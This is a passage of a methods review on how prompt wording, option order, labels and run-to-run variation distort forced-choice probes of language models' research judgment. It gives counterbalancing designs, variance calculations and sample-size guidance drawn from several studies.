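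The average score across the nineteen models was almost the same for the two prompts, 51.8% for prediction and 51.9% for own judgment. Individual models' scores differed much more between prompts. Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% with the own-judgment prompt, and Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%. Nine models did better with that prompt, eight did worse, and two, including Fable 5, scored the same. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise on 92 pairs.

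The choice of prompt affects which model scores highest. Fable 5 leads at 60% under the prediction prompt, but Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 both reach 62% under the other prompt. Haiku 4.5's score seems to be an artifact of the four proposals that appear most often, since it drops to 53% on the pairs without them, while Opus 5 stays at 62%.

Reasoning effort also helped less under the own-judgment prompt. Extra reasoning may help more with predicting what a described person would think than with forming a view, but the additional background in the prediction prompt could equally explain the result.

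When a prediction prompt includes examples of the expert's past ratings, a model can also score well by learning that person's habits, though it may still be poor at judging proposals. In one justification, a model based its choice on the expert usually giving a 3 and tending to mark down projects built on synthetic data. Baig and colleagues often found such shortcuts and left the examples out of the main test.

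The choice of prompt depends on what the score should measure. If the answer key records somebody's preference, asking the model to predict that preference fits the key, and a wrong answer is an error. Asking for the model's own judgment is better for learning which way it would take a project, but a mismatch with the key is then only a disagreement. Using both prompts on every question is more informative than using either alone. A model that predicts the authors' choices well but would choose differently has its own preferences. A model that matches the key on neither prompt may not have understood the project.

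### Fixing the wording in advance

Evidence from other tests is mixed on how much pure rewording matters. Subasic and colleagues had five models judge text under five wordings that people had rated as close to equivalent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.89 between reruns of the same prompt. Across wordings it fell to 0.24 in the paper's text, or 0.40 in its table. Closer similarity in meaning between two wordings did not predict closer agreement, and no wording was best on every task. The wording could also change the ranking of the models under evaluation. On one test of factual answers, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, but on one dialogue test the ranking never changed.

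*AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are, compared a baseline prompt with five hand-written rewordings. The correlation between model rankings under any two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested something closer to research judgment, using two similar prompts that asked models for the 20 most important genes from the same list of borderline candidates. For some models the two selections barely overlapped, although each prompt gave very stable results when repeated. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, but a model that makes the same pick every time a prompt is rerun may still change it when the prompt is reworded.

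By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models after rewording 262 questions about what to deal with first. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) had models stand in for people in behavioral studies. Rewording the role and instructions moved scores by up to 13.3 points, but always by less than changing the design of the simulated person did.

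Nobody can tell beforehand which case a new probe will resemble, so its builders have to measure the effect, and they have to settle the wording before seeing the results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models are swayed by an irrelevant number shown before a question, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher who was free to choose a combination afterward could have reported almost any conclusion. The effect is smaller in TASTE, where reporting each model's better score from the two prompts would raise the average from 51.8% to 53.9% without any model having improved.

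For a forced-choice research probe, the following procedure would cover most of the problems above.

1. Write the main prompt and publish its exact text before the first scored run. State how many earlier versions were tried and on which models.
2. Write at least four neutral versions that contain the same information. Avoid words that hint at an answer, as *AlienBench* did when it kept words like "extraterrestrial" out of its prompts.
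3. Have people or models who didn't write the versions check that they mean the same thing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* dropped 23 of 285 rewritten questions at this stage, and its authors then read 50 of the rest themselves.
4. Keep changes of content apart from changes of wording. Removing the goal or asking for the authors' choice alters the task, so a different score under those prompts is a finding about the model, whereas a different score under a neutral version is measurement error.
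5. Run every question under every version, in both orders, and run the main prompt a second time to measure ordinary run-to-run change.
6. Report the score under each version, the lowest and highest, and the share of questions on which the model's pick never changed. If several models are being compared, report whether their ranking changed too.

This takes few prompts. The future-direction probe has 160 prompts per model, so a main prompt, four neutral versions and one repeat come to 960 per model. A complete run of one version on all eight models takes 1,280, slightly fewer than the roughly 1,330 already used for the rewording test on the selected picks.

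A builder could try many prompts, keep the one that gives the desired result and only then publish it as the plan. Vaccaro accepts that nothing prevents this, and relies on the disclosure of pilot runs to make it riskier. The spread of results across versions also gives some protection, because a prompt chosen for its result will tend to stand out from the others.

A majority vote across the versions can supplement their individual scores but shouldn't replace them. Subasic and colleagues got their best match with human ratings by keeping only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed, but they used rating scales with several possible scores. With two options and five wordings, one option always has a majority, so the same rule would discard nothing. A stricter rule, such as requiring four of the five wordings to agree, would discard the questions on which the model is least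 sure, and the score on the rest would probably overstate the model's judgment.

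## How position and labels change the pick

The order of the options and the letters or numbers that label them carry no information about the research, but they can change which direction a model picks. The usual A/B swap can reveal such an effect, but it changes an option's position and letter together, so it can't show which one caused it.

### Separating place from letter

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of swap to separate the effect of position from the effect of labels. The table shows each swap applied to the biomedical question from Trehan and Chopra's probe. The options are better tools for the search agents and human oversight of those agents.

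| Version | First line | Second line | What changes for the tools option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Better tools | B. Human oversight | |
| Symbols swapped | B. Better tools | A. Human oversight | Its letter |
| Order swapped | B. Human oversight | A. Better tools | Its place |
| Both swapped | A. Human oversight | B. Better tools | Its letter and its place |

The last row is the ordinary A/B swap, which changes each option's letter and position together. This swap changes the pick of a model that always chooses the first line and of a model that always answers A. Swapping only the letters changes the pick of the model that always answers A, while swapping only the order changes the pick of the model that always chooses the first line.

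Wei and colleagues ran the three swaps on six models from 2023, using six multiple-choice tests with two to five options per question. They measured the share of questions on which the pick changed. The results below are for Winogrande, a commonsense test whose two-option questions are the closest in format to a research pair.

| Model | Symbols swapped | Order swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
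| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 23.9% | 10.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1% | 45.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1% | 29.8% | 40.5% |

Nearly every pick changes for both Llama models under the ordinary swap, so they look the same there. The other columns show that the 7B model was choosing by position and the 13B model by letter.

Let *d* be how strongly a model prefers the tools direction on its merits (negative if it prefers oversight), *p* its pull toward the first place and *l* its pull toward the letter A. The model picks tools in the original layout if *d* + *p* + *l* is positive, and after the ordinary swap if *d* − *p* − *l* is positive. If both pulls are positive, the pick changes whenever *d* lies between −(*p* + *l*) and *p* + *l*, a range of width 2*p* + 2*l*. Swapping only the letters changes the pick over a range of width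 2*l*, and swapping only the order changes it over a range of width 2*p*.

If the model's preferences are spread evenly over these ranges, two pulls in the same direction add up under the ordinary swap, and two pulls in opposite directions partly cancel. The separate rates for PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro add up to about 34% and 61%, close to their ordinary-swap rates of 34.6% and 61.6%, as expected if the pulls act in the same direction. GPT-3.5's separate rates add up to 52%, but only 40.5% of its picks changed under the ordinary swap, so its pulls probably opposed each other on some questions.

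A model can therefore pass the ordinary swap even if it favors both the first position and the letter B, because biases of equal strength cancel on every question. This does no harm while the probe keeps its format, but replacing the letters with numbers could produce an order effect.

Across all six tests, order mattered more than symbols in 17 of 18 comparisons for PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern. According to Wei and colleagues, earlier work by Zheng and colleagues (2023) had identified the symbols as the main cause. The two groups may have reached different results because they tested different models on different questions. The only way to find out whether order or symbols matter more in a new probe is to run the three swaps on the models it will test.

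### How large the effect can be

In an early study, *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions with three to five options. Both models' accuracy changed when the options were reordered. GPT-4 had the smallest gap, 13.1 points on a logic test where it normally scored 92.3%. InstructGPT had the largest, about 74 points on the same test.

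Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured these gaps by using the correct answers to look for, on each question, one order in which the model was right and another in which it was wrong. The gap is the difference between the resulting best and worst total scores, so it measures the share of questions on which the order can decide whether the model is right. Shuffling the options at random would change the total score far less, because questions gained would mostly offset questions lost. A question with four options also has more chances to produce a change than a pair, because it has 24 possible orders instead of two.

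A changed answer doesn't show whether the model had a preference to begin with. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) addressed this in *Fragile Preferences* by asking each question at temperature 0 and then many times at temperature 1, where answers vary much more. They showed the options in both orders equally often and sorted each preference into one of three types.

- **Robust:** the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0, and picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
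- **Fragile:** the pick depends on the order at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 the model picks one option more than half the time.
- **Indifferent:** the pick depends on the order at temperature 0, and the answers split evenly at temperature 1.

They illustrate a fragile preference with a model that values option *a* at 5.0 and option *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0 it picks *a* when *a* is first (5.2 against 5.1) and *b* when *b* is first, so it appears to have no preference. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction is added to the value of the first option, the model picks *b* 37.5% of the time when *a* is first and 87.5% of the time when *b* is first. Over both orders it picks *b* 62.5% of the time, which shows the preference that was hidden at temperature 0.

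Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between resumes and between wall colors for a child's room. They sorted the colors into four quality tiers, giving twelve combinations of model and tier. At temperature 0, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one color. In those eight, the order had made the model pick its less preferred color about half the time at temperature 0.

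Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which neither color won consistently, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often order decides an ordinary choice. The other four combinations may also have been fragile. With 100 answers per pair, a preference weaker than about 60 to 40 would usually not reach significance.

The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini favored the first color in the top two tiers and the second color in the bottom two. If the same holds for research directions, a probe that mixes strong and weak pairs could show no average preference for either position even though order decides many of the picks.

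With three options, a model can also favor the middle one. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle color every time in the second-lowest tier at temperature 0. Llama 3 8B never chose the middle color in the second-highest tier and split its picks evenly between the first and the last.

### Yes-or-no questions

A probe could also describe a single direction and ask whether the project should pursue it. This removes the competing directions, but a yes-or-no answer has its own biases. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured them in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 23 combinations of model and amount of reasoning. Its 1.35 million trials cover only 20 moral dilemmas, 18 of them in the main analysis, so its estimates are less certain than the number of trials suggests.

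A model may answer "yes" because it favors the word, because of where the word appears on the page, or because it agrees with what the question proposes. To separate these, Huang asked about each dilemma in two ways, "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and printed "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the rest. A consistent model that answers yes to one question should answer no to the other, so a model that answers no to both is responding to something besides its view of the dilemma.

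Huang scores this inconsistency from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a bias toward "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Its score when "no" came first works out to about −0.49 from the published components. The average of the two, −0.70, is the bias toward the word "no", because the word stays the same when the order changes. Half the difference, −0.21, is the bias toward whichever option comes second.

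This test can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for agreeing with the question, since "yes" always means agreement. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant agreement, which came first, and whether the question asked about approval or opposition. Averaged over these variations, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning still had a pull of +0.42 toward agreement, the largest of any configuration. In the ordinary yes/no format its total bias was only −0.08, which is not clearly different from zero, probably because a pull against the word "yes" canceled its pull toward agreeing.

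Asking a model to choose between two named research directions prevents a tendency to agree with the question from affecting its pick, because neither direction is the "yes" answer. "Should the project build better tools next?" and "Is A better than B?" can both be answered "yes", so two models with the same view of a project could answer them differently if one tends to agree with the question.

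Huang also found that the direction of position bias varies between formats. In the yes/no questions, every sizeable position effect in a Claude model favored the last option, and both Google configurations favored the first. With other labels, the same model could favor the opposite position. Someone who measured a model's bias on yes/no questions couldn't safely use it to correct the model's answers to A/B questions.

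Reasoning reduces some of these pulls. With substantial reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's total bias moved toward zero by 0.70 and Haiku 4.5's by 0.31. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not remove the pull of the word. A probe should record how much the model actually reasoned, because this can differ from the requested effort. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

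### Order effects on research choices

Test takers in TASTE state the probability that one of two proposals is the preferred one. Baig and colleagues measured how far this probability moved when the proposals swapped places. For Qwen3.7-Max, the most sensitive model, it moved by 25 percentage points on average, enough to take a proposal from a 60% chance of being the better one to 35% and reverse the pick. For Fable 5, it moved by only 4 points.

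Some of this movement would have happened without a change in order. When Baig and colleagues reran the same prompt in the same order, Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities still moved by 16 points. Fable 5, Kimi K3 and Haiku 4.5 moved as much on a rerun as they did when the order changed, so the published averages show no sign of an order effect in those three. GPT-5.6 Luna moved by 17 points when the order changed and 8 on a rerun, which is much stronger evidence of an order effect. Across the nineteen models, the average movement was about 12 points when the order changed and 8 on a rerun. Baig and colleagues report the size of the changes but not their direction, so the figures don't show which position a model favored.

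Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower on TASTE, with a correlation of −0.46, even though each score averages over both orders. With nineteen models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.76 to −0.01, so the relationship could be very weak. Most of the scores are close to chance. Order sensitivity may not cause the lower scores, since a model with no clear preference between two proposals would be easily influenced by their order and would also often be wrong.

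The clearest evidence about particular positions comes from Trehan and Chopra's pilot of the future-direction probe, which gave each model 35 three-option questions, three times each. The correct answer was A in 19 questions, B in 10 and C in 6. Most of the nine models chose C far more often than it was correct. Qwen3 Max chose C in 65 of its 105 answers, although C was correct in only 18 of the 105.

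To see how much position mattered, Trehan and Chopra asked three of the models every question three times, with the keyed option once each at A, B and C.

| Model | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Expected score, pilot's placement | Expected score, balanced placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 25.7% | 51.4% | 68.6% | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 71.4% | 53% | 58% |
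| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7% | 60.0% | 68.6% | 65% | 65% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first three. Under the pilot's placement, for example, Qwen3 Max's expected score is (19 × 25.7 + 10 × 51.4 + 6 × 68.6) / 35, or about 40%. Balanced placement gives each position the same weight and raises this to 49%. The pilot understated Qwen3 Max's score by about 8 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 5, because the key was most often at the letter these models were least likely to choose. Gemini 3 Flash's score was unaffected.

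Placement also changes how the models compare. With the key at A, Gemini 3 Flash beats Qwen3 Max by 40 points. With the key at C, the two are level and Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly ahead of both.

Qwen3 Max scored twice as high with the correct answer at B as at A, so it seems to have avoided A in addition to favoring C. A pull toward C alone would have left those two scores about equal. It is unknown whether the model avoided the letter A or the first position, because each option's letter and position moved together.

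For the original pilot, Trehan and Chopra reported scores of 42.9% for Qwen3 Max, 54.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, which differ somewhat from the calculated scores. The difference is within one question for Qwen3 Max and Claude Opus 4.5, and two or three questions for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger difference may be ordinary variation, because Gemini 3 Flash's answers to about a quarter of the questions changed between identical runs.

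Because of the pilot, Trehan and Chopra switched to pairs and showed each pair in both orders, but order still affected some picks. The next table compares the pilot with the main test for the eight models that took both.

| Model | Pilot answers that were C (key at C: 17%) | Pilot questions whose answer varied between identical runs | Pairs in the main test whose pick depended on order |
|---|---|---|---|
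| Qwen3 Max | 62% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 59% | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50% | 29% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 26% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 14% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37% | 54% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 9% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 26% | 14% |

Even if order had no effect, a model's pick would sometimes change between the two orders through random variation. The third column gives a rough idea of how often to expect this. For Qwen3 Max, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pick changed with the order about twice as often as the answer varied between identical runs, so order probably influenced them. For the other five models, random variation alone could explain the result. The comparison is rough because the pilot had three options and three runs, which leave more room for an answer to vary.

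A model's lean toward one option in the three-option pilot did not reliably predict how much order affected its choices between two options in the main test. GPT-5.2 Pro chose C in 59% of its pilot answers but had the lowest order dependence in the main test. Three-option results are therefore a poor guide to behavior on two-option tests, and probably vice versa.

The main test produced 121 order-dependent picks across the eight models, but Trehan and Chopra's tables don't divide them into AA and BB answers, so the direction of these picks is unknown. A real pull would produce mostly one letter for a given model, while random variation would produce both about equally. The test also can't distinguish fragile preferences from indifference, because that takes repeated runs at a higher temperature. The human participants saw each pair in one random order, so there is no comparable figure for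 people.

### Where the pull comes from

*A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) attributes selection bias partly to training data. Web pages and teaching materials contain many lists, in which early labels such as "A" and "1" appear more often than later ones, so an uncertain model may default to them. Later training can add to the bias if the correct answers in its examples often have the same letter or position.

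The account is plausible, but most of the evidence goes against the part about early labels, which predicts a lean toward A. On a school science test, five of the six models Wei and colleagues tested chose A less often than it was correct. The sixth, Llama 2 7B, chose A 57% of the time, though A was correct 23% of the time. Qwen3 Max and Claude Opus 4.5 also did worst when the correct answer was at A. Skewed examples in later training could explain a lean toward any letter, but testing that would require access to the training data.

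He and colleagues also point to the structure of the models. In most current language models, each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones, so early text has more opportunities to influence what follows, which could favor the first option. But the methods models use to represent word order tend to weaken the influence of distant text, which could favor the last option.

One mechanism favors early options and the other favors late ones, so together they can explain almost any result after the fact. They also predict that models neglect the middle of a text, but GPT-4o-mini sometimes preferred the middle of three options. The usual evidence for these effects comes from long documents, while the options in a research probe may be only one sentence each.

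Other studies in the survey identify components inside a model that push it toward certain answers regardless of content. This is more direct evidence, because researchers can suppress a component and see whether the bias shrinks. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't have for most of the models in these probes. The survey has not been peer reviewed, and it reports no new experiments.

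There is better evidence that position matters most when a model is undecided. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed this after finding that order sensitivity rose with the error rate. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, and many of these questions had two very similar leading options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". The models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions when asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. But the paper gives no figure for the other questions, so the models might have answered yes to most questions.

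Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also removed the least likely options, leaving only the model's top two. Accuracy hardly changed. For example, GPT-4's score on a commonsense test went from 84.3% to 84.2%. The hard part seems to be choosing between the top options, so reducing a probe from three options to two may not make a close decision easier.

Huang's study supports the same explanation more strongly because it measured each model's view of a dilemma separately, using ratings on a scale instead of yes/no answers. It then models the chance of picking an option as σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's view, *m* is the pull of the format, and *s* describes how gradually the answer changes as the view changes.

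For example, with *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, a model with no preference (θ = 0) picks the option 62% of the time when the format favors it and 38% when the format works against it, a gap of 24 points. With a fairly strong preference (θ = 0.6), the figures are 97% and 92%, a gap of 5 points. The format's pull is the same in both cases, but it changes the pick rate much less when the preference is stronger.

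A model can therefore show a small order effect without being robust. Huang's example is Gemini 3 Flash, whose total bias in the yes/no format was near zero. But it was near undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas, and the fitted model shows two large pulls in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning also showed almost no bias, but it was near undecided on 17 of the 18, so its result is much better evidence of robustness.

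Uncertainty explains when order matters but not which position models favor. Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with some standard learned in training, and so pick the first option more often when the options are above that standard and less often when they are below it. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why models prefer the middle of three options.

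Choices between research directions are likely to be close calls. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed at first, and good distractors are designed to be plausible. A model that compares such options carefully may often rate them nearly equal, and then even a slight bias toward a position or label can decide its answer. An evaluator could reduce order effects by keeping only pairs with an obvious winner, but those pairs would require little research judgment.

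## Choosing a counterbalancing design and the number of runs

An evaluator can balance out position and label bias in a forced-choice probe by asking each question in several versions. Each extra version adds a prompt, but designs with fewer versions leave some biases in place. The evaluator also has to decide how often to repeat each version and how many questions to write.

### What each design balances

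The table compares five designs for questions with *k* options.

| Design | Prompts per question with 2, 3 and 4 options | What it balances | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1, 1, 1 | Place, roughly, over many questions | The effect of order on any single question |
| An order and its reverse | 2, 2, 2 | Which of any two options comes first | Middle places against outer ones, with three or more options |
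| Rotation through every place (*k*) | 2, 3, 4 | Place | Sequence and neighbors, with three or more options |
| All orders (*k*!) | 2, 6, 24 | Place, sequence and neighbors | Whether place or letter caused an effect |
| Rotation crossed with rotated labels (*k*²) | 4, 9, 16 | Place and letter separately | Sequence and neighbors, with three or more options |

If each of 80 pairs gets one random order, the keyed option will come first between 31 and 49 times in about 95% of draws, so a model that always picks the first option could score anywhere from 39% to 61%. Putting the keyed option first in exactly 40 randomly chosen pairs removes this risk without adding runs, but it still doesn't show which picks depended on the order.

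Showing the options in one order and its reverse covers every possible order for a pair, but not for three or more options. With three, the middle option stays in the middle. With four, the first option moves to last and the second to third, so each option appears in only two of the four positions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested which letter preferences remain after combining each order with its reverse, by adding artificial preferences to models' recorded answer scores. Combining the orders canceled a preference that fell steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. About half of the models' own letter preferences on four-option questions, measured by their standard deviation, also remained.

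Rotation puts every option in every position but keeps most neighbors together. Rotating 1234 gives 4123, 3412 and 2341. Option 1 comes directly before option 2 in three of the four orders, and options 1 and 3 are never adjacent.

The distance between a distractor and the correct answer can affect how often a model picks that distractor. In *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025), the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the distractor closest in meaning to the correct answer was 43.6% when the two were adjacent and 33.4% when they were apart. These are presumably shares of the wrong answers, since the model got about 67% of the questions right in both arrangements. The arrangement therefore mostly affected which wrong answer the model gave.

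With four options, the orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 avoid this problem in the same number of runs as rotation. Each option appears once in each position and comes directly before every other option once. For any two options, each comes before the other in two of the four orders.

### Three options, worked in full

With three options, no set of three orders balances both position and sequence. Call the keyed option K, a strong distractor M and a weak distractor N. The table shows all six orders and the picks of two imaginary models. One always picks the middle option. The other rules out N and picks whichever of K and M comes first.

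| Order | Pick of the model that favors the middle | Pick of the undecided model |
|---|---|---|
| K M N | M | K |
| N K M | K | K |
| M N K | N | M |
| K N M | N | K |
| M K N | K | M |
| N M K | M | M |

Using an order and its reverse, such as K M N and N M K, is fair to the undecided model because it picks K once and M once. But the model that favors the middle position picks M both times, which looks like a stable preference for the distractor. If the evaluator had started from N K M, that model would have picked K both times and earned full credit.

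Rotation has the opposite weakness. The first three rows are one rotation, and over them the model that favors the middle picks each option once and scores 33%, as it should. The undecided model picks K in two of those three orders and scores 67%. It scores 33% over the last three rows, the other possible rotation. It scores 50%, matching its indifference between K and M, only over all six orders.

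For 80 questions, using an order and its reverse takes 160 prompts per model, rotation takes 240, and all six orders take 480. A reasonable compromise is to use one rotation for a random half of the questions and the other rotation for the rest. This needs 240 prompts and makes the average score fair to both imaginary models, although option order can still bias the result for each single question.

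Rotation also misses some order effects. Ok and colleagues point out that the share of questions whose pick changes across the rotated orders is a lower bound on the share that changes across all orders. To claim that a pick is stable under any order, an evaluator has to test every order, which is practical with three options (6 orders) but rarely with five (120).

### Balancing the labels

The ordinary two-prompt A/B swap shows each option in both positions and under both letters, so averaging the two results cancels any constant bias toward a position or a letter. The four-prompt design, which crosses order with letters, is needed only to tell whether position or letter caused an effect. A test builder could run it on a sample of questions and use the two-prompt swap for the rest.

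Some evaluators replace A and B with random letters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. They labeled each pair with two different random letters and presented it in both orders under four versions of the prompt, with or without a role (such as a professional comedian) and with one of two wordings of the question. Taking *M* samples of each combination gives 8*M* answers per pair.

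According to the published algorithm, the program draws the letters once per pair, before it changes the order, so each item keeps its letter in all 8*M* prompts for that pair. If a model favors the letter A, the item with that letter benefits every time. This does little harm to a ranking of 50 items, because each item meets 49 others under different letters. It would do more harm in a research probe, where every pair counts separately, because random letters that stay with their options balance a pair less well than the ordinary swap. Drawing new letters for each prompt turns the letter effect into noise, and exchanging the two letters halfway through the runs removes it from the average.

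Another approach is to remove the option labels, but the only result for it here is hard to interpret. Jeong and colleagues measured how unevenly Claude 3 Haiku spread its answers across the four option positions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Removing the labels roughly halved the unevenness, and shuffling the options reduced it by more than 80%. Accuracy was about 67% without labels and 65% with shuffled options, but it fell to 23.8%, about chance, when both changes were made. Jeong and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts. A fault in matching unlabeled answers to shuffled options seems at least as likely, because neither change alone lowered accuracy much.

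### Why the same order has to run twice

A short calculation shows how much of the disagreement between two orders comes from the order itself and how much from ordinary variation. Suppose a model picks one direction with probability *p*₁ when that direction comes first and *p*₂ when it comes second. Two answers from different orders disagree with probability

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁).

Two answers from the same order disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) for the first order and 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) for the second. The average of these is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂), and subtracting it from the expression above leaves (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

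Only this squared difference comes from the order. Suppose a model picks a direction 70% of the time when it is listed first and 50% of the time when it is listed second. Two of its answers will disagree 50% of the time if the order differs between them and, on average, 46% of the time if the order is the same. The 20-point order effect adds only four points of disagreement. An evaluator who saw only the 50% could not tell that nearly all of it was ordinary variation.

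Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove that variation. In Trehan and Chopra's three-option pilot, between 45.7% and 91.4% of questions got the same answer in all three runs, depending on the model. The share of questions without a full match overstates how often two runs differ, because a mismatch is more likely among three runs than between two. If a model's answer varies between two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, three runs fail to match with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*) and two runs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so two runs differ about two thirds as often. With this correction, the share of order-dependent picks in the main test for Qwen3 Max, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is about three times the expected variation rather than twice, which makes a real order effect in these models more likely.

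In TASTE, Opus 4.6 appears more sensitive to order than Haiku 4.5. Both models changed their stated probabilities by an average of 10 percentage points when Baig and colleagues switched the proposals, but on a rerun in the same order, Haiku 4.5 still moved by 10 points and Opus 4.6 by only 3.

Subtracting the rerun figure from the reordering figure can also mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved by 24 points when the order changed and by 19 on a rerun, a gap of 5, while GPT-5.6 Luna moved by 17 and 8, a gap of 9. If order effects and random variation are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the squares of their sizes add. The part due to order is then about 15 points for both Gemini 3.1 Pro (√(24² − 19²)) and GPT-5.6 Luna (√(17² − 8²)). The two models may be equally sensitive to order, although Gemini 3.1 Pro is much noisier.

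Two runs per order are enough to estimate ordinary variation across a whole probe. This takes four prompts per pair, or 320 for 80 pairs. Judging a single question takes far more runs. An evaluator needs about 36 per order to reliably detect that a model picks a direction 80% of the time when that direction is listed first and 50% when it is listed second.

Without repeats, an evaluator can still check whether a model's order-dependent picks mostly favor one place. The future-direction probe had about 15 such picks per model, and with 15 picks, a lean is significant at the 5% level only if at least 12 favor the same place. This test detects a consistent lean but misses a model that favors the first place on some questions and the second on others.

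Variation across repeated runs may also not be just noise around one preference. Chawla and colleagues found that models often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. These cycles were more common than a single ranking with random error could explain, even when the prompt and the order stayed the same. They favor the explanation that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared 50 US cities by population, it seemed to place Denver near the top in two rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ranking it used most. Chawla and colleagues inferred these rankings with a statistical model, and no independent evidence confirms them. Still, a 60 to 40 split across runs may not mean that a model finds two research directions nearly equal, and a single run would show only one side of the split.

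### How many questions

A score's margin of error depends mainly on the number of questions. For a score *s* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). At a score of 55% this gives ±11 points for 80 questions, ±8 for 160 and ±5 for 320. On the future-direction probe, Claude Opus 4.5's interval runs from 44.1% to 65.4%.

Adding questions reduces the margin of error more than repeating runs does. Suppose a model scores 60% on single answers and gives its usual answer to each question 90% of the time. One run of 80 questions has a margin of ±10.7 points. Four runs of the same questions reduce it to ±9.1, while one run of 320 questions, which collects the same number of answers, reduces it to ±5.4. Repeats mostly help to interpret individual picks, so a builder with a limited budget should run each order at most twice and spend the rest on new questions.

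Comparisons between models can be more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models answer the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors on 54 of the 80 pairs and GPT-5.2 Pro on 46. Trehan and Chopra's figures on agreement between models imply that both agreed with the authors on 39 pairs, so Gemini 3 Pro alone agreed on 15 and GPT-5.2 Pro alone on 7. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time, so the ten-percentage-point gap is weak evidence. Llama 4 Maverick agreed on 36 pairs. Gemini 3 Pro alone agreed on 23 pairs and Llama 4 Maverick alone on 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

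### Questions that share a source

These calculations treat every question as independent, but several questions can depend on the same paper or proposal. The future-direction probe has about four pairs from each of its 19 papers. If a model misreads a paper's findings, it may get all of that paper's pairs wrong. The pair identifiers also suggest that each keyed direction appears with two different distractors, so there may be only about 40 keyed directions.

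The loss of precision depends on how strongly answers within a group are correlated. For groups of *m* questions with a within-group correlation of *r*, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 4.2 pairs per paper and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.32, so the 80 pairs give about the same precision as 61 independent pairs. With a correlation of 0.3, they give the precision of about 41, and the margin at a score of 55% is ±15 points, compared with ±11 for 80 independent pairs.

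An evaluator can measure this loss by resampling whole papers.

1. List the papers and, for each, the number of pairs and the number of keyed picks.
2. Draw as many papers as the probe has, at random, allowing the same paper to come up more than once.
3. Include every pair from each drawn paper, as many times as the paper came up, and compute the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

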